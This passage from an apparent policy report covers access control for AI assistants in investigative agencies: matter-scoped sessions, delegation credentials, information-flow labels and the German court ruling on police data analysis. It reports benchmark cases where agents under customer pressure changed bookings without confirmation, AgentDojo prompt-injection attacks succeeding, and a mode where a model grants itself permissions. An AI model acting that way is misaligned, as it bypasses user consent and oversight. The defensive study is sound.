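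8. The software deletes the working data, including the context window, saved search results and temporary files. The log stays, and so does anything the investigator filed in the case. An assistant with a memory may keep more than that, which is a separate problem.

Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling a credential doesn't recall a request that another service has already accepted. If the assistant submitted an export one second before the session closed, the export goes ahead unless the receiving service can cancel it.

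### Effective permission

What a session may reach is its effective permission, the overlap of what the user, the matter and the purpose each allow:

E = U ∩ M ∩ P

For the investigator, U is the 100,000 passages their general rights cover, and M is the 2,000 passages in matter 26-0117. Suppose 150 of those 2,000 come from bank statements that a court released only for tracing payments, and the investigator opened the session to review price approvals. P then leaves out the bank statements.

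| Passages | Number | User allows | Matter allows | Purpose allows | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26-0117, except bank statements | 1,850 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,850 |
| 26-0117, bank statements | 150 | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| 26-0342 | 3,000 | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Other records the investigator may read | 95,000 | Yes | No | Varies | 0 |
| All other records | 900,000 | No | No | Varies | 0 |

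The session can reach 1,850 passages, less than 2% of what the investigator may read. If a promotion gave the investigator access to another 50,000 passages, the session would still reach only 1,850, because none of the new passages would belong to the matter.

U has to be the investigator's rights, not the assistant's, because an assistant that serves the whole agency usually runs under an account that can read everything. If the gate checks that account's rights by mistake, a temporary clerk on the fraud matter could read documents in that matter that the agency reserves for lawyers.

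### When a session fails to attach to its matter

If M is missing, the search may cover all of U ∩ P, because a database query with an empty filter often runs without the filter. The investigator's session could then reach most of their 100,000 passages, including the complaint if its label doesn't restrict purpose, while the screen still displayed 26-0117.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes two failures of this kind in an enterprise AI platform where people work in shared workspaces. In one, the sign-in software couldn't attach a session to its workspace, so it silently fell back to the user's global rights. In the other, the call that enters a workspace reported success even when the attachment had failed. Users believed they were working inside the workspace, and the audit record showed a restriction that was not in force.

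Both failures occurred in one vendor's system, so they don't show how common the problem is. But neither involved an attacker. They resulted from ordinary decisions by competent engineers about handling errors, and falling back to something that works is normally good engineering. Other platforms have probably done the same at some point.

The vendor fixed both by making the system fail closed, so entry to the workspace fails if the attachment fails. Similarly, if the gate can't complete a check for a matter-scoped session, it must refuse to open the session rather than open one with wider access. A missing matter number must match no records.

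The dummy records that test labels every day can also test each new session. Before the first question, the gate could search for one dummy record in matter 26-0117 and one in another matter. If it finds the one from the other matter, it would close the session. Unlike a success message, this tests the route that real searches will take.

### Passing rights to other agents

An assistant may start sub-agents to handle parts of a long task, such as one to read invoices and another to read emails. Tallam describes two unsatisfactory ways to give them access rights. If each sub-agent inherits all the user's rights, one that needs only invoices can read far more. Sub-agents that work only under their own accounts may be unable to finish the job.

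The usual answer is that rights may shrink as they pass from one agent to the next but never grow. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds this rule into the credential, which is a chain of signed blocks. The first block sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and the number of times agents may delegate. An agent that delegates adds a block, which can narrow those limits but not widen them. Applied to the fraud matter, the chain might look like this:

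- The gate lets the main agent search and summarise 26-0117 for 30 minutes, with at most two delegations.
- The main agent lets a sub-agent search invoices in 26-0117 for ten minutes, and gives "find approvals of price increases" as the reason.
- The sub-agent tries to start another agent with access to 26-0342. The new block goes beyond the one before it, so the credential fails the check and the search never runs.

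Each check takes under a millisecond. In a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the whole scheme added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds. It rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, although these were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but not delegation beyond the permitted depth or delegation with no stated reason.

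A reason is required, but nothing checks whether it is true or even meaningful, so "inv" would pass, as it did for licence plate searches. The budget also caps each credential separately and keeps no running total across them. If a session may export 50 pages and the main agent passes that limit on to two sub-agents, they can export 100 pages between them without breaking any rule. Zhou and Zhang propose fixing this with a shared count, from which an agent must reserve its share before it acts.

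### When to check

Suppose the investigator opens the session at 10:00 and the assistant runs a first search at 10:10. At 10:20, a supervisor takes the investigator off the matter. The assistant tries a second search at 10:25 and has an answer ready at 10:30. Tallam distinguishes three times when software can check rights: at the start, at each access, and before delivery. The table shows what a check at each time would do here.

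| Rights checked | Search at 10:10 | Search at 10:25 | Answer at 10:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Runs | Runs | Delivered |
| At each access | Runs | Refused | Delivered, using the first search |
| Before delivery | Runs | Runs | Withheld |
| At each access and before delivery | Runs | Refused | Withheld |

Checking permissions only at the start is inadequate. A check at each access stops new reading, but the passages read at 10:10 stay in the context window, and the model can still use them in what it writes. If the software checks only before delivery, the model reads records for someone who has lost the right to them, and an email it sends at 10:26 will have gone out before the check.

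Tallam notes that checks at each access can break a task halfway through, while checks before delivery can waste computing on an answer that is then withheld. These drawbacks seem small for questions about case files, so an agency should probably do both, although neither check affects what the investigator already read on the screen at 10:15.

A credential's lifetime matters most when the system checks nothing else. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent that made 100 calls per unit of time after losing access.

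| How the agent's access ends | Calls after access was withdrawn |
|---|---|
| The credential expires after 60 units of time | 6,000 |
| The agent checks its rights every 23 units | 2,400 |
| The authority sends out a cancellation, which takes 5 units to arrive | 500 |
| The credential expires after 50 calls | 50 |

The first three numbers grow with the agent's speed, but the last does not. This matters more than the exact numbers, which follow from the settings (100 calls multiplied by 60 units is 6,000). In a slower simulation of a bank, the four methods were much closer together, at 15 to 35 calls, and sending out a cancellation did best.

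With a 30-minute credential and no other checks, an assistant that runs 20 searches a minute and gets ten passages from each could retrieve 6,000 passages after the investigator is removed. That would cover all of matter 26-0117 unless many of the results were repeats. Prakash prefers credentials that last less than an hour to a system for cancelling them, but expiry within an hour would not help much here.

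If the gate checks the staff list before every search, each credential is in effect valid for one search. Parakhin warns that frequent rechecking slows agents down, but one lookup takes very little time compared with the seconds a model needs to write an answer. When a lookup shows that the investigator has left the matter, the gate should also clear the context window, because withdrawing a credential does not remove what the agent has already read, as Parakhin notes.

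### Credentials for a single task

Within a matter, software can narrow permission further to a single task, as Zhu and Wang's certificates do.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in OAuth, the standard most applications use to access a user's account in another application. OAuth can give an agent permission to make transfers, but it can't limit that permission to only transferring $100 to Bob. The paper's system, PAuth, treats the user's written task as the permission.

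Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account. The user signs the text, and the agent sends it to both banks. At Chase, a language model translates the task into simple code, and ordinary software extracts from it the one call Chase should expect, a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a transfer of $100. If the agent tries to send $101, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

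Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, after rewriting vague tasks to include every detail. PAuth let all 100 tasks through and referred all 634 wrong calls to the user. With the original wording, it also referred 29 of the 100 tasks to the user because they left out details such as a time or an amount.

This would work well for the assistant's more consequential actions. If the investigator asks it to send the March invoice total to a named auditor, software can work out the only correct email. It would work badly for search, because nobody can derive the right search terms from "who approved the price increases?" PAuth treats anything a model comes up with along the way as unapproved, so every follow-up search would interrupt the investigator. For searches, the gate can fix the matter number and let the model choose the search terms.

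PAuth also shows the task to every service involved. That is fine between two banks, but an investigator's task may name a suspect, and the agency may not want an outside records service to know whom it is investigating.

PAuth also does not keep sessions apart. Sharma and colleagues leave that to each server, and warn that if a server doesn't do it, an agent can take a call approved in one session and reuse it in another. The investigator could easily have both matters open in two windows. Each credential should therefore carry its session's identifier, and the gate should refuse it if it arrives from a different session.

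### Working out what a call needs

A gate can block a call only if it can determine which records the call will touch. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) has each application supply this information. The application arranges its resources in a tree, and a permission combines a place in the tree with an action such as read or write. A case system might divide its tree by matter, then document type, then month.

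When an agent makes a call, a function written by the application's developers lists the permissions the call needs. The software then subtracts the permissions the agent has, one at a time, and allows the call only if nothing is left. Suppose the assistant asks for everything from March in matter 26-0117 but may read only invoices and emails. Subtracting those leaves the March bank statements, so the software refuses the whole call. It can also report which permissions were missing, so the assistant can ask again for just the invoices and emails.

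AC4A offers four ways to handle a refusal. The agent can ask the user for permission, look for a workaround, or have a model draft the missing permission for the user to approve. In the fourth, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, a model grants the permission itself and the agent tries again. They say this is not secure, and it is unsuitable for an investigative agency.

AC4A depends on the developers' function being right. If the function lists only January's records for a call that also reads half of February's, AC4A will allow the call to anyone with permission for January. Web pages carry a further risk, because AC4A shows the agent any part of a page that nobody has mapped to a permission. This is convenient for headings and logos, but if the case system's supplier added a panel of related matters to the page, the assistant could read it until someone noticed. An agency would want unmapped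 parts hidden by default.

### Withholding tools

Software can also control what the assistant may do at each point in a conversation. Developers often write such rules into the model's instructions, for example that it must get a clear "yes" before it changes anything. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) instead hides tools from the model, as Zhu and Wang's gateway does, and updates which tools it can see as the conversation goes on. The model can't see the tool for changing a booking until the customer has said yes.

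Sikaroudi tested this on 50 airline customer service tasks, with simulated customers who at first refused to confirm and told the agent to "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent running on GPT-4.1 made changes without confirmation in 13 of the 50 tasks, and one running on Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. With Concordat, neither model made any unconfirmed changes.

The count of zero violations is partly built in, because the same search for words such as "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the violations. That search would also accept "yes, but not that one", so a confirmation button would be better. The ordinary agents' failures are the more useful finding. They followed the rule when customers were cooperative but broke it under pressure, and the benchmark often did not penalize the violations. In the first pressured run with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation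 still received full marks, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

Enforcement had no statistically significant effect on how many tasks succeeded. Haiku completed 105 of 128 runs with Concordat and 112 without, and GPT-4.1 completed 22 of 50 with it and 20 without. In most of the runs that Haiku passed only without Concordat, the agent with Concordat had given up and transferred the customer to a person.

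In a matter-scoped session, the assistant would have no search tool until the gate had attached a matter. It could draft an export, but would get the tool for sending it only after a supervisor approved. Concordat lets developers mark this kind of approval as a step that the model can request but only a person can decide. Concordat also rejects a modified version of an agent if it skips one of the original's steps, which would help an agency whose field offices build their own variants.

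### How law firms and police separate cases

Law firms were separating matters long before they had AI, because they often hold secrets of clients whose interests conflict. They use ethical walls, which restrict who may see or discuss a matter. If a wall fails, a court can disqualify the whole firm from a case.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, argues that assistants should follow the same lines. In *Agents and Ethical Walls*, a statement on the company's website, Pereyra (2026) calls for the matter to be the product's basic unit and "a hard security boundary" instead of a tag on a document. An agent that can't confirm that a document belongs to the matter should skip it and flag the uncertainty. Pereyra also advises firms to have the assistant use the walls already set in their document and conflict-of-interest systems, rather than maintain a second set for AI. Every retrieval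 and session should be logged, because a court will want proof that the wall worked.

Legora, another legal AI company, describes a working version in its help page *Client Matter Centricity*. Legora links each workspace to one matter in iManage, a document system many firms use, and copies the matter's access list. When staff change access in iManage, the change passes to Legora, but changes never pass from Legora to iManage.

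According to the help page, Legora copies permissions from iManage in the background, and the copying may lag, so someone who loses access in iManage can keep it in Legora for a while. Legora also copies permissions only for whole matters, not for single documents. If an agency used the same arrangement and restricted one sealed document within 26-0117, that restriction would not carry over to the assistant. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither description includes test results.

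Some police assistants also work case by case. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that 35 law enforcement agencies are in the early stages of adopting Longeye, which searches evidence such as phone calls and financial documents. Each case file is self-contained, and Longeye draws only on what police have uploaded to it. It links its findings to their sources and keeps an audit trail. A detective in Oklahoma City said it had cut the time spent listening to murder suspects' jail calls from about 20 hours a week to less than five. Most of the cases involved are still undecided, so courts have hardly tested the results.

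The police in Anchorage, Alaska, have adopted Closure, a competitor to Longeye, according to Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026). The Record describes similar products from Tranquility, Truleo and Allometric.

Separating cases by upload is simple and fairly robust. If nobody uploads the whistleblower's complaint to the fraud file, no search of that file can return it. But the uploaded files are copies, so when a court seals a document, someone has to remember to delete it from the assistant too. When a detective leaves a case, someone may have to remove them from two access lists. The detective also chooses what to upload, so evidence that helps the defendant can be missing from the start.

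### Work that has no matter yet

A tip reaches an agency before anyone has opened a matter for it. If the assistant requires a matter number, the clerk who handles tips can't use it. If the assistant falls back on the clerk's general rights, the agency has deliberately built the failure that Tallam describes.

For agents that must explore first, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration and requiring separate approval for anything beyond it. An agency could apply this by opening a small matter for each tip, with a number, one or two assigned staff, a legal basis for assessing tips and an expiry date a few days away. Sessions under that matter could read the tip, public records and the agency's manuals.

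The clerk will also want to know whether the agency already has a case about the firm in the tip. A direct answer could reveal the whistleblower's complaint. Instead, the clerk could submit the firm's name, and the software could send any match to the supervisor of the existing matter. The clerk would get the same acknowledgement whether or not there was a match. If the tip deserves an investigation, a supervisor opens a full matter, the clerk moves the tip into it, and work continues in a new session.

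A single permanent number for all tips would be easier to run, but staff would soon use it whenever they had no better number, like typing "investigation" as the reason for a plate search.

Some work doesn't start from a case. Oklahoma's prison service is testing Longeye on the nearly 50 million minutes of prisoners' phone calls that it monitors each year, and on data from 6,700 contraband phones. The Indiana Lawyer reports that data from one phone revealed a planned assault on a prisoner, which officers prevented. The prison service could give this monitoring a matter number, a legal basis and a staff list. But the number would restrict very little, because the matter would contain every call. The service would have to rely mainly on limits on who may search and for what.

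In an emergency, such as a tip about an attack that night, a duty supervisor could open a provisional matter within a minute or two, assign two people to it and allow one-hour sessions. Every search would then have a matter number, even before the legal basis was complete. The supervisor would have until the next day to complete it. After that, the matter would close and its results would stay locked until someone reviewed them.

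If the case system is down during the emergency, the gate could use a saved copy of the staff lists, but anyone removed since the last save would still get in. An agency might accept that risk only when there is a threat to life and the copy is no more than a few hours old.

### Rebuilding an answer from the log

Months later, a defence lawyer may ask how the assistant reached an answer. By then the matter may have closed, the staff list will have changed, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. Under Tallam's standard, a reviewer should be able to judge from the log alone whether each access was authorised, without running the task again or consulting current permissions. Running it again would prove little, since a model can give a different answer to the same question.

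For the session that lost its investigator halfway through, the log might read as follows.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The investigator opens 26-0117 to review price approvals. The matter is open, the investigator is assigned, and both dummy-record tests pass. |
| 10:10 | The question, word for word. The filter the index applied: 26-0117 without bank statements. Ten passages returned and copied into the context window, with record and version numbers. |
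| 10:12 | The main agent starts a sub-agent, which may search invoices until 10:22. |
| 10:20 | A supervisor removes the investigator from the matter. |
| 10:25 | The model's follow-up query, word for word. Refused because the investigator is not assigned. |
| 10:30 | The draft answer, with the model's name, version and instructions. Delivery refused, session closed, working data deleted. |

The entry for 10:10 records the filter the index applied, not the one the session requested. On Tallam's platform the two differed, which made the audit record wrong. The gate should also write the log itself. In Prakash's design, an agent can sign a record of its own results, which prevents later tampering, but by default nobody else checks what the agent reported.

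Version numbers matter because records change. If someone corrects an invoice in June, the reviewer still needs to know what it contained in March. If the log stores a reference to each passage instead of its text, no copy of the passage stays in the log after the document is sealed. The questions and answers will still contain details of the case, so the log needs the same access restrictions as the matter.

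Forensic Focus' *Managing GenAI Risk In Police Investigations* advises police to save prompts, drafts and outputs with timestamps, case numbers and user IDs, and to record the changes people make to an AI draft. That record would show whether the investigator corrected the draft or accepted it as written.

An agency also uses the log to trace the effects of a filing mistake. Suppose a clerk files one of the whistleblower's emails under 26-0117, and nobody notices for a month. Correcting the label stops further searches from finding the email, but the agency still has to identify every session that retrieved it, even if the answer never cited it, and every report that used answers from those sessions.

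## Limits on combining records from different matters

Cross-matter synthesis is an answer that draws on the records of more than one matter. The hypothetical investigator's assistant would be doing this if it used both the invoices in 26-0117 and the whistleblower's complaint in 26-0342 to explain the price increases. Working on the two matters in turn is different, because the investigator uses a separate session for each, and any connection between them is one the investigator notices without the software combining the records.

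By default, matter-scoped sessions prevent an assistant from combining records from different matters. Agencies sometimes have good reasons to allow it, but permission to read each of two files doesn't settle whether someone may receive an answer that combines them. Tallam treats this as a separate authorisation question with no established technical solution.

### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms faced a similar problem long before AI assistants. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans should not advise its competitor. The analyst may advise either company, but not both. Brewer and Nash modeled this practice mathematically in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* in 1989. In Britain, the Stock Exchange's version of the policy already had the force of law.

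In the model, all records about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. A person may open a record if they have already opened something in the same dataset, or if they have opened nothing in that conflict class. A new analyst can therefore start with Oil Company A, Oil Company B or Bank A. After reading Oil Company A's records, the analyst may still read Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. The computer has to log what each person has read, because two analysts with the same job can have different permissions.

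Suppose the hypothetical agency treats each matter as a dataset and puts 26-0117 and 26-0342 in one conflict class, because it promised the whistleblower to keep the complaint out of other cases. Once the investigator opens one matter, they can't open the other, even in a separate session, so the agency has to assign a second person to it.

Brewer and Nash prove that the smallest workable number of staff equals the number of datasets in the largest conflict class, so five conflicting matters need at least five people. The real number can be higher because people choose freely which datasets to open. In one example, five analysts each cover a different car company, but all five have also chosen Oil Company A, so none of them may open Oil Company B's records.

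The model's second rule lets people write in a dataset only if they have no access to confidential records in any other dataset. Without it, someone who may read both Oil Company A's and Bank A's records could copy Oil Company A's plans into the bank's file, where an analyst for Oil Company B might read them. If the agency put the two matters in different conflict classes, the investigator could read both but could then write in neither, not even to add a note of a phone call. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that a person can write to only one object under this rule, and only early on. That would make the rule unusable for most casework.

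Brewer and Nash also warn that the wall must apply to the person, not to each program the person runs. Otherwise, someone could read both sides by using two programs. Similarly, if the wall applied to each AI agent separately, the investigator could send one to read the fraud file and another to read the complaint, then read both reports.

A matter-scoped session is less strict than a full wall between cases. It keeps the assistant from combining records from two cases, but a person assigned to both can still read both. This seems right for most pairs of cases, since investigators are supposed to learn from their other work. An agency should probably keep the full wall for cases where the danger is that one person would know what is in both.

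### Labels that follow the information

A wall restricts what people can open, while information-flow labels restrict what happens to the text afterwards. As with Palantir's markings, anything made from several labelled records inherits the restrictions of all of them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the label lists the permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text derived from both. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) connects the two approaches by treating the wall itself as an information-flow policy.

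For an answer that draws on both of the investigator's matters, the rule is

readers of the answer = readers of 26-0117 ∩ readers of 26-0342

Suppose the investigator and a supervisor are assigned to both matters, while three colleagues are assigned to only one.

| Text | Matters it inherits | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice | 26-0117 | Investigator, supervisor, analyst, prosecutor |
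| The complaint | 26-0342 | Investigator, supervisor, complaints officer |
| An answer using both | 26-0117 and 26-0342 | Investigator, supervisor |

The investigator may read the answer but can't save it in either file. The analyst and the prosecutor can read the fraud file but aren't cleared for the complaint, and the complaints officer can read the complaint file but isn't cleared for the fraud case. Costa and colleagues apply the same test before an agent sends anything, requiring that everyone who can read the destination be allowed to read the data.

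The cautious rule is that an answer inherits the labels of everything in the model's context window, because nobody can reliably trace which words in the window produced which words in the answer. If the search returned nine invoices and one passage from the complaint, the answer inherits the labels of both matters even if it only repeats a date from an invoice. Later answers in the same conversation inherit both too, because the passage is still in the window. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method, by Siddiqui and others, which identifies the inputs that influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone.

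Labels spread further each time someone reuses an answer. Suppose ten matters have ten separate teams, and only the director is cleared for all of them. Only the director may then read a summary of fraud trends across the ten, or any memo that quotes it. Adding a source can shorten the list of permitted readers but never lengthen it. Eventually someone with authority has to approve a text for wider release and remove the inherited label. If the agency makes that too difficult, staff will retype the findings from memory, and the new text will have no label.

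### What enforcement costs

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that slows the spread of labels by hiding text from the model. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data and gives the model only a placeholder. The model can call another tool on the stored text without reading the text itself. To get information about the text, it can query a second, isolated model that has no tools, and FIDES can limit that model to answering yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so a policy can allow it even if it would block a paragraph. In the hypothetical agency, the isolated model could answer whether the complaint concerns the same contract as an invoice, without the main model seeing the complaint.

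Researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o and no label checks, a basic agent carried out 152 of the planted attacks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. But the checks also reduced the share of tasks the basic agent completed without attacks, from 75% to 37% on office tasks, from 99% to 38% on banking and from 93% to 20% on messaging. With the same checks on, FIDES completed 59%, 53% and 48% of those tasks. It did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, where the checks rarely interfered.

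In these tests, FIDES hid data based on its trustworthiness rather than its secrecy, so the results show how burdensome spreading labels can be, but separating legal matters could be more or less burdensome.

A second approach keeps a more detailed record of what led to what. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a system since renamed FORGE. It stores every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with links to the earlier events it may depend on. Before an agent acts, a monitor outside the model follows the links backwards and checks everything it finds against fixed rules.

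Suppose one sub-agent summarises the invoices, another summarises the complaint, and a third merges the two summaries and tries to save the result in the fraud file. A rule forbids saving text in one matter's file if the text depends on a record from another matter. The monitor traces the merged text back to the complaint and blocks the save. The monitor would let the first sub-agent save its own summary there, because that summary depends only on the invoices. A chronological log would show only that some agent had opened the complaint earlier.

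Palumbo and colleagues tested the monitor on a team of agents that researches drug side effects and must get a supervisor's approval before consulting certain government data. Without the monitor, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. Approval given in one agent session did not carry over to the next.

They also used AgentDojo to compare two sets of rules in the same monitor. One spreads labels through everything the agent has read, as FIDES does. The other checks each action separately for whether the user requested it and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. All three rows show results for GPT-4o with a standard defence that repeats the user's request.

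| Rules enforced | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Spreading labels | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Checks on each action | 62.5% | 0.9% |

With the checks on each action, agents completed almost twice as many tasks as with the spreading labels, and protection was nearly the same. More specific rules can even raise task success. In airline customer service tests with newer models, the average rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, partly because agents corrected their mistakes after the monitor refused an action.

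Neither system checks the agent's final reply to the user, a gap that matters for case files. Costa and colleagues treat these replies as harmless and check only tool calls. The few attacks that still succeeded against Palumbo and colleagues' monitor changed the final reply. An investigator's assistant mostly produces replies, so its gate would have to check them as well as the exports.

### Why agencies combine records

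Separate cases may involve the same offenders. When the German state of Hesse wrote a law for its police analysis software, it cited the neo-Nazi group NSU's murders across Germany, which had exposed serious problems in how information reached investigators. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that finding such connections is a legitimate aim and that slower manual searches don't achieve it as well.

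Agencies also want to avoid investigating the same target twice. If two teams are watching one bank account, an arrest by the first can ruin months of work by the second. A phone analysis system that ICE plans to buy would have to connect to a national platform that detects when different agencies are investigating the same number or account, according to La Nación's *El ICE estudia un contrato tecnológico*. To detect an overlap, the agencies need to share the numbers but not the records behind them.

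The third reason is that prosecutors must disclose evidence that clears a suspect, even when an assistant confined to one matter can't find it. A warning that two cases overlap isn't enough here, because somebody has to read both files, though it doesn't have to be the fraud investigator.

### Controlled ways to combine

A hit/no-hit check tells an investigator only whether a match exists, without revealing the matching record or its matter number. For example, the investigator submits a bank account number, and a separate service compares it with the records of every matter. This works well for account numbers but badly for common names. FedScoop reports that HSI's Peter Hatch called working out which records belong to which person one of the unit's most impactful uses of AI, which suggests that matching people is hard.

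Even a single yes-or-no answer can reveal too much, because an investigator who gets a match on the firm's name learns that another case exists and, in a small agency, may be able to guess which one. Repeated checks reveal more. If the service accepted questions about groups of people, an investigator could identify one whistleblower among 500 employees with nine yes-or-no answers. Searching one name at a time could take hundreds of checks and would stand out in the log. The service should therefore accept only exact identifiers that already appear in the investigator's matter, and limit how many each session may submit.

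For confidential matters, the service could treat a hit like a match on a new tip and notify only the supervisor of the case that holds the record. This protects the whistleblower, but it relies on that supervisor to act. If they ignore the message, nobody on the fraud case will know it was sent.

When a connection is confirmed, the supervisors can open a joint matter with its own number, legal basis, staff list and closing date, and choose which records to include. Joint matter 26-0501 might contain all 2,000 passages from the fraud case and the 12 passages from the complaint that discuss pricing. A session opened for the joint matter could retrieve those 2,012 passages but not the other 2,988 from the complaint. Answers would carry the joint matter's label, and everyone on its staff list could read them because officials had already approved that combination of records for those people.

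Someone outside the fraud team should have to approve adding records to a joint matter, since that team benefits from every record it adds. Otherwise, joint matters may grow to cover much of the agency, because adding records is easier than justifying leaving them out. Opening a joint matter also puts the selected passages in a file that defence lawyers may later obtain.

If even those 12 passages are too sensitive, a separate team can read both files and pass on only approved findings. It might advise the fraud investigators to request the minutes of the firm's March pricing meeting. They would then get the minutes from the firm in the usual way, and the complaint would never enter their file. The same team could look for evidence that clears a suspect. The team would need people who work on neither case, and they might miss something that only the fraud investigators would recognise as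 important.

Brewer and Nash allow disguised information to move freely across their wall, but only if there is enough of it to hide where it came from. A single complaint about one firm is unlikely to be enough. If only six people attended the March meeting, a request for its minutes may expose the whistleblower.

### The German judgment on police data analysis

Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. The software automatically took in data from three police databases, including the general case management system, which also holds information about witnesses, people who file complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. When the Federal Constitutional Court heard the case in December 2022, the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it. Hamburg had a law nearly identical to Hesse's but had not yet used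 it.

On February 16, 2023, the court ruled that both laws were unconstitutional where they allowed automated analysis as a precaution against future crimes. That power accounted for about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases. A separate power to analyse data to avert a danger stayed in force because the court found the complaints against it inadmissible.

The judgment ties what the police may analyse to the reason they collected the data.

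1. The police may reuse data for its original purpose, even in a new investigation. The same authority must use it for the same task and to protect the same legal interests. They don't have to establish the original danger or suspicion again.
2. A new purpose needs its own basis in law. For data from intrusive surveillance, the court asks whether the constitution would allow the police to collect it again for the new purpose by comparably intrusive means. German police could not tap a phone to find out why an employee keeps arriving late, so a wiretap from a fraud case could not be reused for that either. The data must also give a specific starting point for further investigation.
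3. Data from bugged homes and hacked computers has stricter limits. Each new use requires an acute danger or at least a sufficiently identifiable one.
4. The analysis needs its own justification as well, because linking lawful records can produce new knowledge, such as a profile of someone's movements. The court noted that the rules on purpose date from a time when people linked records by hand and could only do so much.

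How much justification the analysis needs depends on the data and the method. The court considered it a minor intrusion to check a person's details against a small, defined set of records. Open searches for unknown patterns, software that rates how dangerous people are, and self-learning systems can be among the most serious intrusions. Serious intrusions are justified only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or the security of the state. By this standard, a hit/no-hit check is much easier to justify than an AI assistant that searches every case for connections.

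The court also held that police must label data to comply with the limits on the purposes for which it may be used. They must label or separate data from highly intrusive measures before the analysis, because identifying its source afterwards is too late. At the hearing, everyone agreed that the police were not labelling data in practice, and speakers agreed that labelling was not possible in the case management system. The court did not decide whether this broke those limits, because the complainants had not properly raised the point.

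It did suggest suitable safeguards, including separate datasets for different purposes and purpose-based access rights. These resemble matter indexes and matter-scoped sessions. Hesse's interior ministry interpreted relevance much more broadly, in a way that excludes nobody. It argued that any piece of data might help prevent a crime, and that anyone recorded in the case system was "involved".

Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its own until September 30, 2023, at the latest, but only when specific facts suggested that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes threatening life or the state would follow. The police had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from phone surveillance, undercover investigators and other serious intrusions.

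In *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (May 2023), Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, known jointly as the DSK, called for police and intelligence services to respect these limits. The GFF, a civil liberties organisation behind the original case, has two more constitutional complaints pending against rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

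### ICE's request for a single platform

On August 10, 2026, ICE asked companies for information about a "Telecommunications Analysis System" for HSI. ICE was doing market research and was not inviting bids or committing to buy anything.

According to Biometric Update, the system would hold at least 10 terabytes of data, including billions of communications records, and serve thousands of users, up to 500 of them at once. It would take in live wiretaps, phone locations, financial transactions, browsing histories and the contents of seized phones, along with ICE's older database files and active case data. Some of this comes from tower dumps, which list every phone that connected to a tower during a given period, whether or not its owner is a suspect. A generative AI assistant would search and summarise all of it in response to ordinary questions, and the system would be able to search across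 active investigations.

ICE describes this as a tool for criminal investigations, not mass surveillance, whereas the German court was reviewing a power to prevent future crimes, so the two are not directly comparable. The court wants limits on data and methods in place before the analysis begins, but the safeguards Biometric Update reports from ICE's request are a log of every AI interaction and a ban on using the data to train outside models. Neither would keep wiretaps from one investigation out of answers in another. A contract could still include access rules, since a request for information doesn't have to include them.

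Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* describes a May 2024 document listing 115 systems and services available to HSI investigators. There was no master database, but investigators could request access to many systems and combine the results by hand in shared mapping and link analysis tools. Each transfer took some effort, and some systems required separate credentials. An assistant connected to all these systems would remove most of that effort, and with it a practical limit on how often people combine records.

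La Nación reports that ICE plans to award Pen-Link, a Nebraska company, a contract without competition for a system with the same storage and user requirements. The contract would run for one year with four possible one-year extensions, and the official notice gave no price. The system would also have to log interactions. A log can show that an answer drew on another team's case, but only after the agent has read that answer.

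## Open-ended prompts and what counts as a search

A matter-scoped session limits which records the assistant can reach, but not what the investigator asks about them. Rules on searching usually assume a database query, in which a person types a name or phone number, the computer looks for it once, and the log shows what the person typed. A supervisor can approve that query in advance because its subject is clear.

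A conversation with an assistant is harder to approve in advance. One prompt can trigger a dozen searches whose wording the investigator never sees. Follow-up questions can gradually move away from the matter, which is called prompt drift. A request such as "who else should we look at?" has no subject until the model picks one.

These problems remain even if the gate works perfectly. A fraud file may hold thousands of a firm's emails, including messages about the illnesses and divorces of employees nobody suspects. Shared databases add to the problem because their records don't belong to any matter.

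### Four prompts in matter 26-0117

Suppose the legal basis for matter 26-0117 covers fraud in the prices that several firms charged the agency. The assistant can search the case file and a shared database of property and court records. In one session, the investigator types these four prompts.

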